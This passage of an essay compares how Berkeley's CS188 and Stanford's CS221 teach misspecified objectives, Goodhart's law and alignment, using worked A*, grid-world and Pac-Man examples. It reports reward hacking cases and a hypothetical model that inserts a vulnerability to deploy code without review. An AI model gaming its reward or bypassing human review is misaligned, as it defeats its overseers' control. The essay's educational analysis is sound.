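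He ended the course by wishing the class a good winter break and telling them to "always maximize your expected utilities". The line was a joke, and it is unobjectionable as advice to people about their own lives, but the spring version of the course had ended with Russell's call to rebuild AI on a new foundation.

### Goodhart's law and fixed objectives

Under "Metrics", Abbeel gave students Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

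Suppose a company counts the tickets its help desk closes. Solving a customer's problem takes half an hour, so in an eight-hour day one worker solves 16 problems and closes 16 tickets. As long as nothing depends on the count, it is a good measure of how much the worker has helped. Then the company starts paying by the ticket. Closing a ticket without solving anything takes five minutes, so a worker who cares only about pay can close 96 tickets a day and solve no problems.

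A machine designed to maximize closed tickets would do the same. Both the worker and the machine optimize a stand-in for what the company wants, and the stand-in fails because they optimize it, so Goodhart's law and Russell's critique amount to nearly the same warning in this case.

However, Goodhart's law is about measures that worked until someone made them targets, while Russell's critique also covers objectives that were never good measures. For example, protein was never a measure of happiness for the family whose robot cooked the cat. The law also doesn't cover the optimizer's abilities, whereas Russell argues that a wrong objective does more harm in a more capable machine.

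The two ideas also suggest different remedies. A manager who knows Goodhart's law might pay only for tickets that customers confirm as solved, or have someone check a sample. These are often good ideas, but they only replace one fixed objective with a better one. Russell wants the machine to treat the ticket count as evidence of what the company wants, so that it has a reason to ask before closing 96 tickets without helping anyone.

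Goodhart's law applies to learned objectives too, because human feedback is also a measure. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) describes a hypothetical chatbot whose raters like a few emojis. Its training rewards emojis, and it ends up putting them in everything. To put numbers on this, suppose the real value of an answer with e emojis is 2e − 0.5e². Answers with no emojis, one and two are then worth 0, 1.5 and 2. A program trained only on these might estimate that each emoji adds about one point. It would then predict a score of about 10 for an answer with ten emojis, which is really worth −30. A program that tracked its uncertainty would account for the lack of data on answers with more than two emojis, and might stop there or ask.

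In another of Dragan's hypothetical cases, a model learns from feedback that its goal is to get its code changes deployed. This works well while people review every change. Later its developers give it more permissions so that it can run experiments, and its best plan is now to insert a vulnerability that lets it deploy changes without review. As with Russell and Norvig's chess player, the objective becomes dangerous when the machine has more options. Dragan adds that the model could do this even if it knew people would disapprove, because their disapproval isn't part of its objective.

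Researchers often call such behavior reward hacking. Van Roy (2025) introduces the term in *Reward Learning* with the story of King Midas, and blames an inaccurate specification of what the king wanted. This explanation is closer to Russell's argument than to Goodhart's law, since turning things to gold had never been a good measure of the king's happiness.

The text of Abbeel's slides doesn't connect Goodhart's law with the rewards that students had spent the term maximizing. An instructor could make the connection in a minute with the spring course's example of the robot vacuum cleaner that dumps dirt to raise its score.

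### How much depends on the instructor

The simplest explanation for the difference between the two terms is that instructors teach what they study. Russell's research focuses mainly on the critique, so he gave it a prominent place in the course.

Some evidence from other terms supports this. Adam Janin, who taught CS188 with Josh Hug in fall 2016, had worked on audio processing and speech recognition for more than 20 years, according to UC Berkeley's *Course Staff*. UC Berkeley's *Fall 2016 Syllabus* (2016) includes a late lecture on speech recognition, but no lecture title that term mentions ethics or alignment. The helicopter became part of the course in 2021 in much the same way. The pattern isn't perfect, since Hug had studied how bacteria make decisions, but no lecture title mentions bacteria.

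But Dragan and Abbeel were also studying this subject. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had criticized traditional agents for taking their reward functions for granted. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists both Dragan and Abbeel as faculty and includes AI safety among Abbeel's research interests. Dragan says she began working on misalignment in 2015. Two years after the course, Dragan (2023) argued in a public talk, *AI Agents That Do What We Want*, that it is too difficult to think of everything in advance and write it down.

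Abbeel taught the critique that same term in a graduate course on learning and decision making, which he ran with Russell. The schedule from UC Berkeley (2021) lists cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the off-switch game for October 12, two days before the CS188 midterm. On October 14, a student presented a paper on inverse reward design, in which a machine treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of the reward the designer wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a guest on November 30, when the readings covered recommendation systems that change their users' preferences.

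So interest in the subject can't be the whole explanation. The two courses had different purposes. UC Berkeley describes the graduate course as covering areas where current methods fall short, unlike courses that teach "fully-proven-out methods". CS188 mostly teaches established methods. An instructor who sees assistance games as unfinished research has good reason to save them for graduate students. Russell believes the standard model is a faulty foundation, and an instructor who agrees with him has good reason to tell beginners.

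Instructors also inherit slides, and few rewrite an opening lecture that already works, so a definition can stay in use after the reasons for choosing it no longer apply. Dragan and Abbeel adapted their first lecture from older slides by Abbeel and Dan Klein, which probably explains the phrase about pre-defined goals. Russell's wording may have spread in the same way, since Baradwaj and Thananjeyan used it in a term when he wasn't teaching.

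These explanations are fairly compatible. Instructors tend to inherit the basic definitions with the slides, while their own research seems to influence the optional lectures near the end. Two terms are too few to measure either effect. Dragan or Abbeel may also have discussed the off-switch game in the middle of the fall course, where Russell and Song had put it.

### From 2022 to 2026

Peyrin Kao, a Berkeley lecturer, taught CS188 with Igor Mordatch in fall 2022, with Russell in spring 2023, and with Mordatch again in fall 2023. Mordatch is known for research on agents that develop complex behavior by competing with one another. Since Kao taught all three terms, comparing the lectures from each term would help separate Russell's influence from that of the shared material. The critique probably depended on Russell if it appeared only in spring 2023, but it had probably become part of the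 course if it was still there that fall.

The available evidence doesn't settle which of these happened, because for most terms it covers the instructors at best.

| Term | Instructors | Evidence on how the course treated objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 2021 | Dragan and Abbeel | A question about worries in the first lecture, ethics and Goodhart's law in the last |
| Spring and summer 2022 | Unverified | None |
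| Fall 2022 | Mordatch and Kao | A course description promising agents for "arbitrary reward structures" |
| Spring 2023 | Russell and Kao | None |
| Summer 2023 | Nicholas Tomlin | None |
| Fall 2023 | Mordatch and Kao | None |
| Spring 2024 to fall 2026 | Unverified | A general catalog description only |

It is therefore unverified whether any term after fall 2021, including spring 2023, had a lecture on alignment or safety, when in the term it came, or whether an exam tested it. It would be surprising, though, if Russell had left the subject out of the spring 2023 course. The source for which term Tomlin taught is *Teaching*, the list of courses on his website.

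Cogak's *CS 188 Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the fall 2022 course description, which contains the same sentence about reward structures that appeared on edX in fall 2016. Between those terms, the instructors changed completely and the fourth edition came out. The repeated sentence is weak evidence about the lectures, since departments often copy descriptions from one term to the next.

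By fall 2022, however, the readings referred to the fourth edition by default. In 2016, the optional reading for the first lecture was chapter 1. If the 2022 course kept that reading, students who did it would have read the full argument against fixed objectives, whatever the lecturers said.

The catalog description is even less informative. An assistant who has worked on the course since summer 2024 quotes it on a page also called *Teaching*. The description lists ten topics, from search to language understanding, and none is ethics or safety, but instructors can add a lecture on either without changing the catalog.

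CS188 also has an online textbook in a public repository, BerkeleyAI's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*. The repository's front page explains how contributors should format the files but doesn't list the chapters, so it doesn't show whether the textbook discusses misspecified objectives. A passage on them could matter more than a single lecture, because the textbook can stay in use when the instructors change. The repository's history would show when someone added any such passage and whether it remained after later revisions.

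## Search, planning and game units that take the objective as given

Whatever an instructor says about objectives in the first lecture, students spend most of the following weeks writing programs that minimize a cost, win a game or collect a reward. In some units the rules of the task define these objectives, and in others the textbook, the assignment or the student does. The effect of a mistake in the objective also differs from unit to unit.

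### The cheapest path, for a given cost

Whoever sets a search problem chooses the goal and the cost of each move. The best-known algorithm for solving such problems is A* (pronounced "A star"). For each place n that it has reached, A* calculates:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of getting to n, and h(n), the heuristic, estimates the remaining cost. A* always extends the route with the lowest f. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first complete route A* selects is the cheapest, because every unfinished route has an f at least as high as that route's total cost, and no unfinished route can end up costing less than its f.

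Suppose a driver wants to get from S to G. The route through A takes 3 + 4 = 7 minutes, and the route through B takes 4 + 5 = 9. The heuristic estimates 4 minutes to G from either A or B.

1. From S, A* reaches A with f = 3 + 4 = 7 and B with f = 4 + 4 = 8.
2. It extends the route through A, since 7 is lower, and reaches G at a cost of 7.
3. No route through B can cost less than 8, so it stops and returns the route through A.

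Suppose the road from A to G passes a primary school at closing time, and the town would rather drivers spend three more minutes than use it. The designer left this preference out of the road's cost. With the extra 3 included, the route through A costs 10. A* reaches G through A at 10, goes back to B because B's estimated total of 8 is lower, finds the route through B at 9 and returns it. Any omitted cost above 2 would change the answer.

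The proof that A* is optimal holds in both cases because it does not depend on where the costs came from. A student who proves the theorem has shown that the program finds the lowest-cost route for the costs it was given, but has learned nothing about the school from the proof.

If the designer's only mistake is to leave out costs that total at most ε on any one route, A* picks a route at most ε worse than the best one. Here the omitted cost was 3 minutes, and the driver's route was only 1 minute worse than the alternative. Small omissions therefore do little harm in search, however good the algorithm is, so Russell's argument depends on designers leaving out something large.

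Students do get a little practice in choosing costs. In Berkeley's Pac-Man projects, which John DeNero and Dan Klein designed, students first solve mazes with a search problem that the staff have defined, then write their own definition for a path that passes through every food dot (DeNero and Klein, 2010, *Teaching Introductory Artificial Intelligence with Pac-Man*). The assignment still gives them the goal. Another exercise in the search project gives Pac-Man different cost functions, and its instructions suggest higher costs for steps in areas full of ghosts. That exercise would be a natural place to ask what else a cost function might have missed.

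### Evaluation functions as proxies for winning

The rules of a game supply the objective. The usual algorithm, minimax, looks ahead through possible moves and picks the one with the best result, assuming the opponent always makes the most damaging reply.

Chess has too many possible continuations for a program to follow each one to the end. The program has to stop after a few moves and use an evaluation function to estimate how good the position is. A designer might add up the values of the pieces, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. This total is a proxy, a stand-in for winning that is easier to calculate.

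A proxy such as material count can mislead a chess program. Suppose one move captures a queen but lets the opponent force checkmate two moves later, while another captures nothing and keeps the position level. A program that counts material after looking only one move ahead scores them at +9 and 0 and takes the queen. If it searched far enough to find the checkmate, it would score the first move as a loss and play the second.

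In chess, a more capable program can do better with the same faulty proxy, which is the opposite of Russell and Norvig's claim about wrong objectives. Chess has a correct objective at the end of every line of play, so deeper search replaces more of the program's estimates with true results. A social media company that uses clicks as a proxy for its users' satisfaction has no such results to reach, so looking further ahead only improves its forecast of clicks.

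In the second Pac-Man project, students write the proxies themselves. DeNero and Klein have them start with a reactive agent whose rules they write by hand, then build minimax and expectimax. Expectimax averages over the ghosts' possible moves instead of assuming the worst one. Both need an evaluation function when the search stops early, and an optional contest rewards the best one.

It is easy to write a bad evaluation function. Suppose a student scores each position as minus the distance to the nearest dot, so that closer is better. Pac-Man is next to a dot, and the next dot is five squares beyond it. Staying put scores −1. Eating the dot scores −5, because the nearest remaining dot is then five squares away, so Pac-Man stays beside the first dot and never eats it. Adding the game's own points fixes this. Eating a dot earns 10 points and each time step subtracts 1, so the totals become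 10 − 1 − 5 = 4 for eating and −1 − 1 = −2 for staying.

This student has written a fixed objective that left out its intended goal, watched a program optimize it, and repaired it. That covers most of the lesson on a small scale. The repair was easy because the student could check the objective against the game's score. An instructor could ask how the student would have noticed the mistake without that score.

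### The grid world and the living reward

Planning problems can also involve chance, unlike the usual route planning and game examples. Russell and Norvig's standard example of a Markov decision process is a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one square. Two squares are exits, one worth +1 and the other, directly below it, worth −1. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. Each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. If the agent hits a wall, it stays where it is.

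The agent also receives a reward of −0.04 in every other square, which Berkeley's slides call the living reward. In the edX version, Klein and Abbeel describe it as a small reward at each step that "can be negative", and say the goal is to maximize the sum of rewards. If the agent reaches the good exit after ten steps, its total is 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.6. A negative living reward is a path cost with the sign reversed, which links this unit to search.

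No rule of the grid world makes the number −0.04. In the third edition's chapter *Making Complex Decisions*, Russell and Norvig write that "we simply stipulate" the reward. They then show how the best policy, meaning the best move from every square, changes when they stipulate something else:

| Living reward | What the best policy does |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Heads for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |
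| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Takes the shortest route to +1 and risks slipping into −1 |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Takes no risks at all |
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits forever |

Six more policies are best for rewards in the gaps, and an exercise asks students to find them.

The cautious policy looks odd because an agent in the square beside the bad exit keeps walking away from the exit into the wall. Each attempt leaves it in place 80% of the time and slips it up or down the rest of the time, but never into the exit. The living reward is so close to zero that waiting barely changes the agent's total reward.

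The first threshold in the table is slightly wrong. Solving the chapter's equations gives −1.6497, the number in the fourth edition. At a reward of −1.64, an agent beside the bad exit still does better by heading for the good one.

### What a hundredth of a point changes

The original −0.04 falls in one of the gaps. With this reward, an agent in the third square of the bottom row takes the long way round to the good exit and avoids the shortcut past the bad one. Solving the equations for each route from that square, with the moves from all the other squares unchanged, shows how close the decision is. If c is the cost of a step:

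- The long way takes 8.42 steps on average and ends in the bad exit 2.6% of the time, so it is worth 0.948 − 8.42c.
- The shortcut takes 4.13 steps on average and ends in the bad exit 12.2% of the time, so it is worth 0.756 − 4.13c.

At c = 0.04, the long way is worth 0.611 and the shortcut 0.591. At c = 0.05, the shortcut is better, at 0.549 against 0.527. The best choice changes at about c = 0.0448. A designer who typed 0.05 instead of 0.04 would get an agent nearly five times as likely to end in the bad exit when starting from that square.

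The living reward is therefore a judgment about risk, though it looks like one about time. Ending in the bad exit instead of the good one loses the agent 2 points, which is as bad as walking 50 extra steps at 0.04 a step, or 40 at 0.05. Nobody could work out which step penalty is right by studying the grid.

A deadline also changes the choice. *Making Complex Decisions* considers the same square when only the next three steps count. The agent must then go up past the bad exit, because it cannot reach the good one in time any other way. With 100 steps, it has time to go round.

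### When the bad exit becomes the best choice

The most extreme row of the table can be understood without probabilities. Suppose moves never slip, and the agent is in the bottom right corner, one step below the bad exit and four steps from the good one. Each step gives a reward of −c.

- The good exit is worth 1 − 4c.
- The bad exit is worth −1 − c.

The agent should take the bad exit when −1 − c > 1 − 4c, which simplifies to c > 2/3. At c = 0.5, the good exit is worth −1 and the bad one −1.5, so the agent makes the longer trip to the good exit. At c = 0.8, the good exit is worth −2.2 and the bad one −1.8, so the agent goes straight into the bad exit.

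In the textbook's slippery version, an agent in this corner stops heading for the good exit at a lower step penalty, about 0.45, because the long route takes more steps and the agent may slip into the bad exit on the way.

If c is negative, so that each step gives a reward, the agent should never leave. A designer who adds a small bonus per step to encourage a robot to keep working might therefore get a robot that never finishes the job.

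*Making Complex Decisions* says that when the reward for each step is below −1.6284, "life is so painful" that the agent heads for the nearest exit. The joke makes the policy easy to remember, but it attributes the behavior to the agent's feelings rather than to a number that a person chose. If the designer meant the agent to avoid the −1 exit no matter what, the agent still planned perfectly, but the designer set the step penalty far too high.

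Editions also differ in how they penalize steps. Hahsler's *MDP* works through the example in code with a reward of +1 or −1 for entering an exit and −0.04 for every other move, so the last step carries no penalty. In the third edition, the penalty applies to that step as well. The value of the starting square is 0.745 in Hahsler's version and 0.705 in the third edition, a difference of exactly one step penalty. In the hand calculation, dropping the last penalty removes one c from both routes, so the threshold stays at 2/3. A designer can change every utility in the table in this way without changing any of the agent's choices, whereas moving the living reward by 0.01 changes what the agent does.

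Instructors teach students to notice that the best policy depends on the reward function. One learning goal of Alice Gao's lecture on MDPs at the University of Waterloo is to give examples of this dependence. The exercises in aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, a public collection for the textbook, ask students to find the thresholds and compare policies for different rewards. In all of this work, students start from a reward and find the behavior. They could use the same mathematics to ask which reward a designer should have chosen, and what that designer would need to know about the people affected.

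In one question in Berkeley's reinforcement learning project, students set part of the objective themselves. They get a grid with a near exit worth 1, a distant exit worth 10 and a cliff worth −10. They have to choose the living reward, the discount factor and the chance of slipping so that the best policy produces a specified behavior, such as taking the distant exit while keeping away from the cliff. Another of the behaviors is never leaving the grid. If the agent never slips, a living reward of 2 with a discount factor of 0.9 works, because collecting that reward forever is worth 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, more than either exit.

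Adjusting the numbers until the machine does what someone wants is the designer's job in the standard model. The assignment makes that job easy by stating exactly what is wanted.

### Pac-Man's score and the autograder

The Pac-Man projects, which apply these units, make up most of the programming that CS188 students do. DeNero and Klein describe four projects, on search, games, reinforcement learning and tracking invisible ghosts. Only the tracking project is mainly about working out what is true, and even there Pac-Man locates the ghosts in order to hunt them.

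The game's code sets the score. Each dot is worth 10 points, and each frightened ghost that Pac-Man eats is worth 200. Pac-Man gains 500 points for clearing the maze and loses 500 for being caught. He also loses 1 point at every step, which is a living reward of −1.

The staff mark the work with scripts called autograders. DeNero and Klein explain that, for the games project, the scripts check that every action is optimal "under the modeling assumptions relevant to each question". They found this much more effective than reading the code. The designers also wanted students to write general algorithms, which have to take the objective as an input. To get full credit, a search program therefore has to solve a sliding-tile puzzle as well as Pac-Man's maze.

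By fall 2021, a program graded all five projects. Dragan and Abbeel (2021) told students in *Introduction* that they expected everyone to get 100% on the projects and that exams were the main form of assessment. A student who got full marks had correctly maximized a series of scores without having to question any of them.

The projects include one example of a small penalty that produces strange behavior. In the games project, students run minimax on a map where two ghosts have trapped Pac-Man, and they have to understand why he rushes at the closest ghost. According to the instructions, he does this because there is a constant penalty for living, so if death looks unavoidable, he does best to end the game quickly.

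Pac-Man is in a corridor with one ghost two squares to his right. The other ghost is around a corner to his left, between him and the last four dots.

- If he runs right, he meets the first ghost at once. He loses 1 point for the step and 500 for being caught, so he ends with −501.
- If he runs left, minimax assumes that the second ghost will come to meet him. He survives one step longer and ends with −502.

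Pac-Man runs to his death to save a single point.

The main fault in this example is in Pac-Man's beliefs about the ghosts, rather than in his objective. The ghosts on this map move at random. If he runs left, the second ghost turns away half the time, and he can then follow it around the corner and eat the four dots in eight steps, for a score of 4 × 10 + 500 − 8 = 532. Otherwise he scores −502. The average for running left is therefore (532 − 502) / 2 = 15, far better than −501. An expectimax program, which averages over the ghosts' moves, runs left and wins about half its games with the same scoring.

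Removing the living cost would not fix the minimax program either. Both directions would then be worth −500, so the program would have no basis for choosing the one that might succeed. This example shows why the third edition treated a wrong belief about the world and a wrong utility function as separate sources of risk. In the grid world, by contrast, the agent that heads for the bad exit has accurate beliefs. The grid world is therefore the better example for showing a fault in the objective. An instructor who teaches both can ask students which repair each agent needs.

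### Whether the critique conflicts with the rest of the course

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig defend the technical units on the grounds that tasks like chess come "with an objective built in". A student who finds a checkmate is therefore not making the mistake described in the first chapter.

A practical argument also supports this order of teaching. A machine that is uncertain about human preferences still has to plan. Robbie, for example, had to compare expected utilities to decide how many paperclips to make. Someone who wants to rebuild search without a known objective has to understand search first. Physics students begin with frictionless slopes for a similar reason, and the simplification misleads few of them.

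But physics courses that begin with frictionless problems add the friction later. The opposing view is that students learn to disregard a warning in the first lecture if months of fixed objectives follow it. A slide from January may be less memorable to them than the projects they stayed up late to finish. Whenever a student's Pac-Man behaves badly on an assigned problem, the fault is in the student's code or in a proxy the student wrote, because the official score is right by definition. A graduate used to this might respond to complaints about a deployed system by looking for a bug in the optimizer instead of questioning the objective.

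Russell comes closest to this view among the instructors, because in the last lecture of spring 2021 he called for rebuilding AI. But he was criticizing how researchers work, and he did not claim that the homework had undone his first lecture. Dragan and Abbeel emphasize matching existing techniques to new problems, which tends toward the opposite view.

The textbook's defense works better for some units than for others. It is convincing for games, where the rules define winning. It holds for shortest paths as a mathematical problem, but a designer had to leave something out to turn the problem of the driver passing the school into a shortest-path problem. The defense is weakest for MDPs, because Russell and Norvig had to stipulate the −0.04 and people use the same mathematics for robots and self-driving cars. The car in chapter 1 has to choose between speed and risk, much like the agent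 deciding whether to take the shortcut.

The critique doesn't logically conflict with the technical units, but a course can still mislead students if instructors never explain which objectives came from the rules and which were somebody's guess. Finding out how often this happens would require studying the students, not just the slides and assignments.

Instructors could address the problem without replacing any algorithms. Stanford's CS221 partly does so with examples of reward hacking. At Berkeley, an instructor could add a few lines to existing exercises. After running A*, students could find the smallest omitted cost that would change the route. After finding the grid world's thresholds, they could say whether 50 is the right number of extra steps to take to avoid the bad exit if it represents a puddle, and then if it represents a child at the foot of a staircase. An autograder could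 check the A* answer, but for the grid world question students would have to explain whom they would ask.

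## Stanford's CS221 and its lesson on reward hacking

Stanford University's introductory AI course, CS221, has required students to write a critique of an objective for credit. It covers much the same topics as Berkeley's course and also has a Pac-Man assignment, but it doesn't require a textbook, so students can finish it without reading Russell and Norvig's warning.

The topic of faulty objectives seems to have entered CS221 mainly through ethics teaching. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Embedded Ethics* describes a program, begun in fall 2020, in which postdoctoral fellows work with computer science staff to write ethics modules for core undergraduate courses. The program's name appears on one of CS221's two alignment lessons, and Veronica Rivera worked on both lessons.

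### The autumn 2023 video

The first lesson is part of the games module in the autumn 2023 materials. *The AI Alignment Problem*, by Caldwell, Kwak and Rivera, sets four learning objectives. Students should be able to describe the alignment problem and the theory behind it, identify examples of reward hacking and negative side effects, evaluate how both arise, and consider the ethical implications. The objectives don't include learning how to prevent reward hacking or negative side effects.

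The lesson's slides are labelled "video content", and CS221's autumn 2023 schedule has two lectures on games but none on alignment, so students probably watched the lesson in their own time.

### Four meanings of alignment

Caldwell and colleagues start with a question that Berkeley's opening lectures mostly skipped, which is what "aligned" means. They give four answers, adapted from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, and raise a problem with each of the first three:

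1. The agent does what I instruct it to do. But I can't put everything I want into an instruction.
2. It does what I intend. But my intentions may be irrational or misinformed.
3. It does what I would want if I were rational and informed. But what I want may be harmful.
4. It does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

The household robot that cooked the cat was aligned only in the first sense. Suppose its owner asks for peanut sauce, not knowing that a guest is allergic to peanuts. A robot aligned in the second sense makes the sauce, while one aligned in the third sense leaves out the peanuts. If the owner knows about the allergy and wants to hurt the guest, only a robot aligned in the fourth sense is sure to refuse.

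Russell's new model is closest to the third meaning, because he treats people's choices as imperfect evidence of what they prefer. He comes closer to the fourth when he proposes that machines ignore preferences for other people's suffering.

The fourth meaning leaves open how a society should define what is right. Caldwell and colleagues offer three procedures and apply each to self-driving cars. One starts from human rights and public rules, such as California's regulations for testing the cars. In another, people choose principles without knowing who they will be in society. Someone who might have darker skin would care whether the cars are more likely to hit pedestrians with darker skin. The last combines people's views through voting and discussion.

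Voting doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three voters rank three possible rules for the cars as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's preferences are circular, like Harriet's among the three hotels, even though each voter's are consistent.

### The robot that moved the table

Reward hacking means scoring highly on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. The lesson's clearest example is a robot that was supposed to move a block to a target position on a table but learned to move the table instead.

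The slides don't give the reward, but a simple one would produce this behavior. The designer could mark the target as a fixed point in the room and give the robot 1 point if the block ends up there. Gripping and sliding the block might work 90% of the time, while shoving the whole table, with the block on it, might work 99%.

- **Stated reward:** 1 point if the block reaches a certain point in the room.
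- **Behavior that maximizes it:** shoving the table, which is worth 0.99 on average, against 0.90 for sliding the block.
- **What the designer wanted:** the block in a different place on the table.

The usual fix is to measure the block's position relative to a corner of the table. The robot then gets no reward for shoving the table, so it slides the block.

A designer following Russell could instead leave the robot unsure which measurement matters. Sliding the block satisfies both interpretations, but shoving the table satisfies only the one based on the block's position in the room. If the robot gives each interpretation a probability of 50%, sliding is worth 0.90 and shoving is worth 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The robot shoves the table only if it is more than about 91% sure that the position in the room matters.

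Uncertainty helps the designer little in this case, because anyone who thinks of including the second interpretation could have written the better reward instead. Uncertainty is more useful when designers can list the things people might care about but don't know how much each matters, as with a car that has to balance speed against comfort.

Caldwell and colleagues attribute reward hacking to misspecified rewards and to new interactions with the environment, such as when a designer's assumption fails. For the first cause, they cite a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and others on inverse reward design, which Abbeel's graduate class also studied. The paper proposes a version of Russell's remedy, but the slides cite the paper only to explain the problem.

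The course's other example of reward hacking is less convincing. A lawyer asked ChatGPT for relevant cases, and it made some up, and the lawyer submitted them to a court. This is reward hacking if ChatGPT's training rewarded answers that merely looked right, but it could also be an ordinary error by a system that predicts plausible text. We can't tell which from this incident alone.

A health care algorithm, which the lesson lists as a general alignment problem, would have made a better second example. It used cost to measure how much care patients needed. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic and seldom goes. That patient's care costs less, so the algorithm ranks them as needing less help.

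### Negative side effects

An agent can also cause harm while doing what its designer wanted. The lesson's example is an autonomous vehicle that splashes pedestrians as it drives past. Caldwell and colleagues explain that the agent's model and objective omit some aspects of its environment. They name misalignment, changed conditions and incomplete knowledge as causes.

The splash could have any of three causes. The car's objective might not include pedestrians' clothes, its developers might have trained it in a dry summer, so that its training included no puddles, or its cameras might not show how deep the puddle is. Adding a penalty for splashing people fixes only the first problem.

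Their second example is an AI system that displaces all the workers in an industry. Calling this a side effect is debatable, since a company may have bought the system to replace workers. As with the propagandist's false article, making the system uncertain about its user's wishes would not protect anyone else. Russell's first principle might protect the workers, if "human preferences" includes theirs.

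The distinction between reward hacking and side effects depends on what the designer wanted. *Pac-Man, now with ghosts*, the homework for the games module in Stanford's CS221, gives a cleaning robot that hides messes under the rug as an example of reward hacking. Its example of a side effect is a social media system that maximizes engagement and spreads conspiracy theories. But if the company used engagement as a stand-in for users' satisfaction, the social media example is reward hacking too. The staff allow students to classify an example as both.

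### Three questions about Pac-Man

The same homework has three questions on alignment. In the first, students run minimax and expectimax on the map where two ghosts have trapped Pac-Man, and explain why only the minimax Pac-Man always rushes at the closest ghost. In the second, they suggest a change to the evaluation function or the utility function that would stop the minimax Pac-Man from dying instantly. In the third, they write two to five sentences describing a realistic case of reward hacking or negative side effects outside Pac-Man.

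The staff introduce the second question by saying that "the burden is on the designer/programmer" often to write a more accurate objective, which is the standard model's remedy. They describe Pac-Man's rush as reward hacking, though it comes mainly from his false belief about the ghosts. Later versions at least tell students to state the assumptions behind minimax in their first answer, which should help them identify that belief.

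Changing the objective can still help Pac-Man. Suppose a student proposes giving him a point for each step instead of taking one away. Running right, into the closest ghost, is then worth 1 − 500 = −499, and running left is worth 2 − 500 = −498, so he runs left, where he has a chance of escaping.

Raising the evaluation function's score for positions where Pac-Man is still alive would not be enough. Minimax predicts that he will die in either direction before its search reaches its depth limit, and it uses the evaluation function only for games that are still going.

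The student's repair also causes a new problem. Suppose Pac-Man is next to the last dot, no ghost is near, and he looks three moves ahead. Eating the dot at once is worth 1 + 10 + 500 = 511. Waiting for two moves and then eating it is worth 3 + 10 + 500 = 513, so he waits. The numbers are the same on every later turn, so he keeps waiting and never finishes the game.

This is a clearer case of reward hacking than the original, because Pac-Man's beliefs are accurate and the fault is entirely in the score. But the staff tell students there is "no need to code anything up", so many probably never see what their fix would do on another map. Asking them to run it on two maps would make the exercise much better.

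Students earned credit for these answers, but watching the video seems to have been optional. CS221's summer 2023 homework had all three questions a term before the video. The spring 2025 version still had them, and told students only that it "would be beneficial" to look at the alignment module first.

In Stanford CS221's 2021 homework, students only had to think about why Pac-Man rushes at the ghost. The homework ended instead with a section on "wicked problems", where people disagree about what would count as a solution. The staff contrasted Pac-Man with managing California's water. A player can replay Pac-Man and count the dots, but each decision about water affects people immediately, and farmers, cities and conservationists want different things.

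The older section came closer to Russell and Norvig's contrast between games and the real world. It also raised a difficulty mostly absent from the newer questions. When Pac-Man dies or a robot hides a mess, everyone can agree on what objective the designer should have written. With water, even asking everyone affected might not settle what a machine should do.

### Constraints and human feedback

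CS221 added technical remedies in a second lesson, for the week on MDPs in spring 2024. Deng and Rivera's *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Systems with Human Intent* begins with a boat-racing game. Researchers wanted an agent to win the race but trained it to get the most points, and it found a way to collect points without making progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* reports that the agent scored about 20% higher than human players on average, so its reward alone would have suggested that it raced well.

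The first remedy, constrained reinforcement learning, separates safety from the task. The designer chooses a cost and a limit, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit:

maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is a policy, J(π) is its expected reward, C(π) is its expected cost, and d is the limit. Suppose a delivery robot has three ways of driving:

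| Policy | Expected reward | Expected near misses a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 3 |
| Medium | 8 | 1 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 |

With a limit of one near miss a day, the robot drives at medium speed. If the designer had instead subtracted half a point for each near miss, the fast policy would score highest, with 8.5 points against 7.5 and 5 for the other two. A constraint prevents a large reward from outweighing safety. It doesn't protect against dangers that nobody listed, and Deng and Rivera warn that an agent may find loopholes in constraints as it does in rewards.

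Deng and Rivera's second remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a system's outputs, those judgments train a reward model, and the system learns to produce outputs that score well on it. This can capture wishes that are hard to write as rules. But Deng and Rivera note that feedback varies in quality, annotation is expensive, and the system can learn to exploit the reward model. They tell students to ask who gives the feedback, whether those people receive fair pay, and what biases they bring.

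Human feedback is the topic in CS221's alignment materials closest to Russell's third principle, that a machine learns preferences from people's behavior. It still leaves out his second principle, that the machine is uncertain about those preferences. Once the reward model is trained, the system normally treats the model's scores as the objective and has no incentive to check with a person when a score might be wrong.

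In the accompanying homework, students program a version of the first remedy for Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. The homework sets 0.065 as an unsafe velocity, and students remove any action that would bring the car to that speed or above. Suppose the car is at the bottom of the valley, moving at 0.0645, and each push adds 0.001. Pushing forward would bring it to 0.0655, so the program removes that action but still allows the car to coast.

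The last question in that homework is more demanding. In it, a company wants to use a residential neighborhood to test self-driving cars that learn by trial and error. Students design two MDPs for the cars, including the rewards and a rule for exploring, and explain how each design could cause or reduce harm. They have to decide for themselves what to reward, whereas in Berkeley's grid exercise they chose a living reward to produce a behavior that the staff had specified.

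### Language models and the latest versions

The 2023 video discussed language models mainly through Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist tweets, and cases that ChatGPT invented. By autumn 2025, the course covered them more. Percy Liang's schedule (Stanford CS221, 2025) marks three lectures as new: "Language Models", "AI & Society" and "AI Supply Chains". It also lists a final homework called "Society".

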